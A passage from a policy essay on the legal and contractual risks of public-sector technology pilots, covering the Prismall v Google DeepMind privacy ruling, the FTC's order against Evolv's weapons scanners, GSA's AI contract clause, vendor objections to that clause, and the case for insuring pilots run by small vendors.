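The procedure also mattered, because a representative action lets one person sue for a whole group without asking each member to join, but only if everyone in the group has "the same interest". Both sides accepted that this required every one of the 1.6 million to have a realistic chance of winning. The courts therefore had to imagine the patient with the weakest case. The High Court judge described someone who had visited once for nothing sensitive, whose record barely mentioned the condition, who felt no distress and who might have made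 it public. The Court of Appeal's example was a patient who announces online that they went to hospital with a suspected broken leg, learned that it was only bruised and got a painkiller.

Prismall's lawyers argued that anything a doctor records about a patient is private, whatever it says, and that a patient who talks about an illness does not release the hospital from its duty. The Court of Appeal agreed that patients can normally expect privacy in their medical notes, but held that the result depends on each person's circumstances. The patient with the bruised leg would lose, so the claim on behalf of everyone failed. In December 2024 the court upheld the High Court's May 2023 decision to strike it out.

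The judges criticised one part of Google's defence. The company had cited press interviews by two patients, including one in which Prismall discussed a liver transplant to encourage organ donation. The court called this reliance on altruistic behaviour "not an attractive one". It did not resolve how much data the testing had used. Google's witness said the testing used data from 200 to 300 patients, while Prismall's side said it used data from all 1.6 million. If Google's figure is right, it would support the objection that the test needed far fewer records than the trust sent.

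The court did not rule that DeepMind had treated the patients lawfully. Both sides accepted that individual patients might sue and win if they were not too late. But the usual time limit in England is six years, and the data feed ended in September 2017, so many of those claims had probably expired. The weakest-patient reasoning did not seem to apply to people who were in the group because of X-rays or blood tests. Prismall's lawyer did not ask to continue for them alone, and Google's lawyer suggested that the group would be too small to make the case worth its cost.

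The group mattered because individual claims could be too small to justify a lawyer's fee. If a court would award £200 for the loss of control and a lawyer would charge £5,000, no sensible patient would sue alone, even though the 1.6 million awards would total £320 million. Patients can still sign up to a joint claim one by one, but they have to know that something happened, and none of the 1.6 million knew about the transfer at the time.

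Lawyers on both sides of such cases expect fewer of them after the judgment. 5 Essex Chambers' *End of the road for representative information law claims* (2025) describes the judgment as the likely end of this kind of claim, and Hill Dickinson's *Court of Appeal supports strike out of representative action* (2025) points to a lower risk of mass privacy litigation for companies. In England, the main option for someone whose data enters a pilot without permission is therefore to complain to the regulator, which in this case required changes but imposed no fine.

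### What Evolv's customers got back

In the United States, a government agency can sometimes act against a vendor on customers' behalf. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took action against Evolv, the maker of the scanners in New York's subway trial. Schools made up half of Evolv's business, and more than 800 of them used its scanners. According to the FTC, Evolv had falsely advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, work faster and more accurately than metal detectors, and cut labour costs by 70%.

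According to the complaint, a school scanner missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022 that someone then used to stab a student. After officials raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%. Evolv later advised schools to divert harmless items by hand and add conveyor belts, which made the system more like the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to replace.

Evolv settled without admitting the allegations. Under the order in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), the company may make claims about its products' performance only if it has competent and reliable evidence for them. It also had to email certain schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 and offer them 60 days to cancel. A school that cancelled would owe only the fees already due by the cancellation date.

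The order's cancellation option helped schools because their contracts ran for several years and gave them no right to cancel. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, notes that Evolv could otherwise have collected every unpaid fee for the full term from a school that left. If a school with a four-year contract at $50,000 a year cancelled after two years, the order would save it $100,000 but would not refund the $100,000 it had already paid.

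The order included no fine and no payment to students. It excluded hospitals, stadiums, any school that had bought 15 or more scanners, and any school that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying. The last exclusion was probably made because a school that had tried the scanners for a month could not blame the advertising alone. But a 30-day trial can easily miss the most important fault, as New York's did when it measured false alarms but not missed guns. Because the exclusion covered even badly designed pilots, a school that had tested the scanners poorly had fewer rights than one that had not tested them at all.

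The FTC probably could not have obtained much more under the section of the law it used, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that this section does not let it recover customers' money. Holyoak supported the case but thought even the right to cancel went too far, because it rewrote the contracts. Another commissioner, Andrew Ferguson, considered it a legitimate order to stop Evolv from profiting from contracts it had won by misleading people. Some customers did not want to leave. One told Cera and Koppelman, in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, that he hoped to buy more scanners.

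### The federal AI contract clause

The FTC acted after schools had signed. GSA tried to improve the terms before contracts were signed, with a standard clause on protecting data in large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. GSA issued the clause at the end of September 2026 as a deviation from its own buying rules, which let it take effect on 19 October, before the formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts.

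The GSA's AI contract clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, including chatbots, AI agents and office software with built-in AI. It does not cover a contractor's internal use of AI. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause overrides conflicting vendor terms, including those a user accepts by clicking a button. An "as is" notice on a website should therefore not override it. But when an employee opens a free account alone, no contracting officer is involved to insert the clause.

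The contractor may give hosting and support companies access to government data only as far as the work requires. The clause also protects records of how the government uses the AI if they would reveal the government's non-public activities or priorities. At the end of the contract, the contractor must permanently delete the data and document the deletion. Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the deletion requirement extends to "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", so it covers some of what a model learned from the data as well as the files. According to PubKGroup, the June draft also banned training on government data, which the White House memorandum on buying AI already restricts.

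The terms on model changes address a problem that older software contracts hardly covered: a vendor can replace the model an agency tested. Before doing so, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new model alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The contractor must also report, within seven days of identifying it, any material change that makes the answers less truthful, increases bias or weakens safeguards. The seven days start when the contractor notices the change, so the agency may already have relied on the worse answers.

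The agency may run its own automated tests on the live system and may suspend the system's use at any time. For AI agents, contractors must provide a summary of recorded steps, such as which sources the system used. Zava recommends using these rights during the pilot, for example by requesting a summary and checking what is missing.

A contractor has 72 hours to tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause. The June draft set the same deadline for reporting an incident (Venable, 2026). The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause. It must use its best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors and must pass the duties on to those that handle government data.

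If the government ends an order because the contractor failed, the clause caps the contractor's liability for the cost of shutting the system down at 25% of the order, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The cap is $500,000 on a $2 million order, but it would be about 12 cents on an order for Gemini at the promotional price of 47 cents. A cap tied to price again protects the buyer least when the vendor charges almost nothing.

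### Objections from vendors and public-interest groups

Vendors' sharpest objections were to the June draft, and several concerned who should answer for a model that another company made. Palantir, whose platform can run other firms' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's AI does. It urged GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that GSA had no authority to make one for the whole government. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Nvidia raised the reverse problem, that a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download may never see government data or deal with the government, and so could not carry out the duties in the draft.

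Contractors' associations had broader complaints. CGP's *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026) objected that the draft departed from common commercial practice and had an unclear scope. PSC (2026), comments from a council of government contractors, welcomed several changes but asked for a phased start and less compliance work.

GSA met some of these objections. It made subcontractors' duties depend on whether they handle government data, which is close to what Nvidia had asked for, and exempted fully open models from the rules on foreign control. In June it had already dropped a demand for a licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements in the final clause but thought parts of it could still keep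 technology companies out of the public sector.

Public-interest groups worried more about politics. The earlier draft had required "unbiased AI principles" and banned partisan judgements in a model's answers. Most of that language is gone, but the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported tests for bias but said people could interpret that phrase very differently. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still use the clause to coerce a vendor, though less easily than before. Both spoke to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

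These objections hardly concern the people in a pilot. The clause protects the government's data and its ability to test and leave, so a claimant wrongly refused by a chatbot gains from it only indirectly.

### Small vendors and public insurance

A serious argument against strict liability terms is that they may keep small companies out of government work. Suppose a start-up with £500,000 in the bank offers a free pilot that has a 1% chance of causing a £2 million loss. The expected loss is £20,000, but a £2 million loss would bankrupt the company. A company the size of Google could easily accept the same terms. If only very large companies can take the risk, buyers will have fewer suppliers to choose from and more lock-in.

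Unlimited liability would not help the office much in this case either. If the company has only £500,000, raising the cap from £500,000 to £2 million does not increase what the office can recover. Once AllHere was bankrupt, its promises were worth little, regardless of how its contract allocated the losses.

Somebody bears the £2 million loss anyway. If the vendor's terms exclude it, the public body is insuring the vendor's experiment, but without charging a premium or inspecting the risk, as an insurer would. If the pilot goes well, the vendor gains a reference customer and perhaps a paid contract. A large public body can absorb a loss more easily than a start-up can, which is a good reason for it to carry some of the risk, but it still needs to know how large that risk is.

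Insurance would address much of both arguments. If an insurer would cover the start-up's pilot for £30,000, the public body could pay that premium itself. The pilot would no longer be free, but its price would include the risk, and the start-up could compete with Google on the product. The insurer would also ask about testing and error rates before agreeing, so the public body would have another check on the pilot from someone with money at stake.

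Vendors of any size should bear uncapped liability for losses they cause by reusing data against instructions, hiding a known fault or lying about test results. They can avoid these losses by behaving honestly, so this term costs a careful start-up almost nothing. Palantir's point about control is fair for errors in a model that someone else built, so a cap makes sense there. The cap should depend on the harm the system could do, because a cap based on the fee would be zero in a free trial.

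The public body chose to run the pilot, so it should compensate anyone harmed and then recover what it can from the vendor. People harmed by the pilot should not have to work out which company's model was at fault. Having to pay first would also give officials a reason to read the terms before they accept a free offer. If nobody will insure a benefits chatbot at an affordable price, the agency can still run a shadow trial, which puts no claimant's money at risk.
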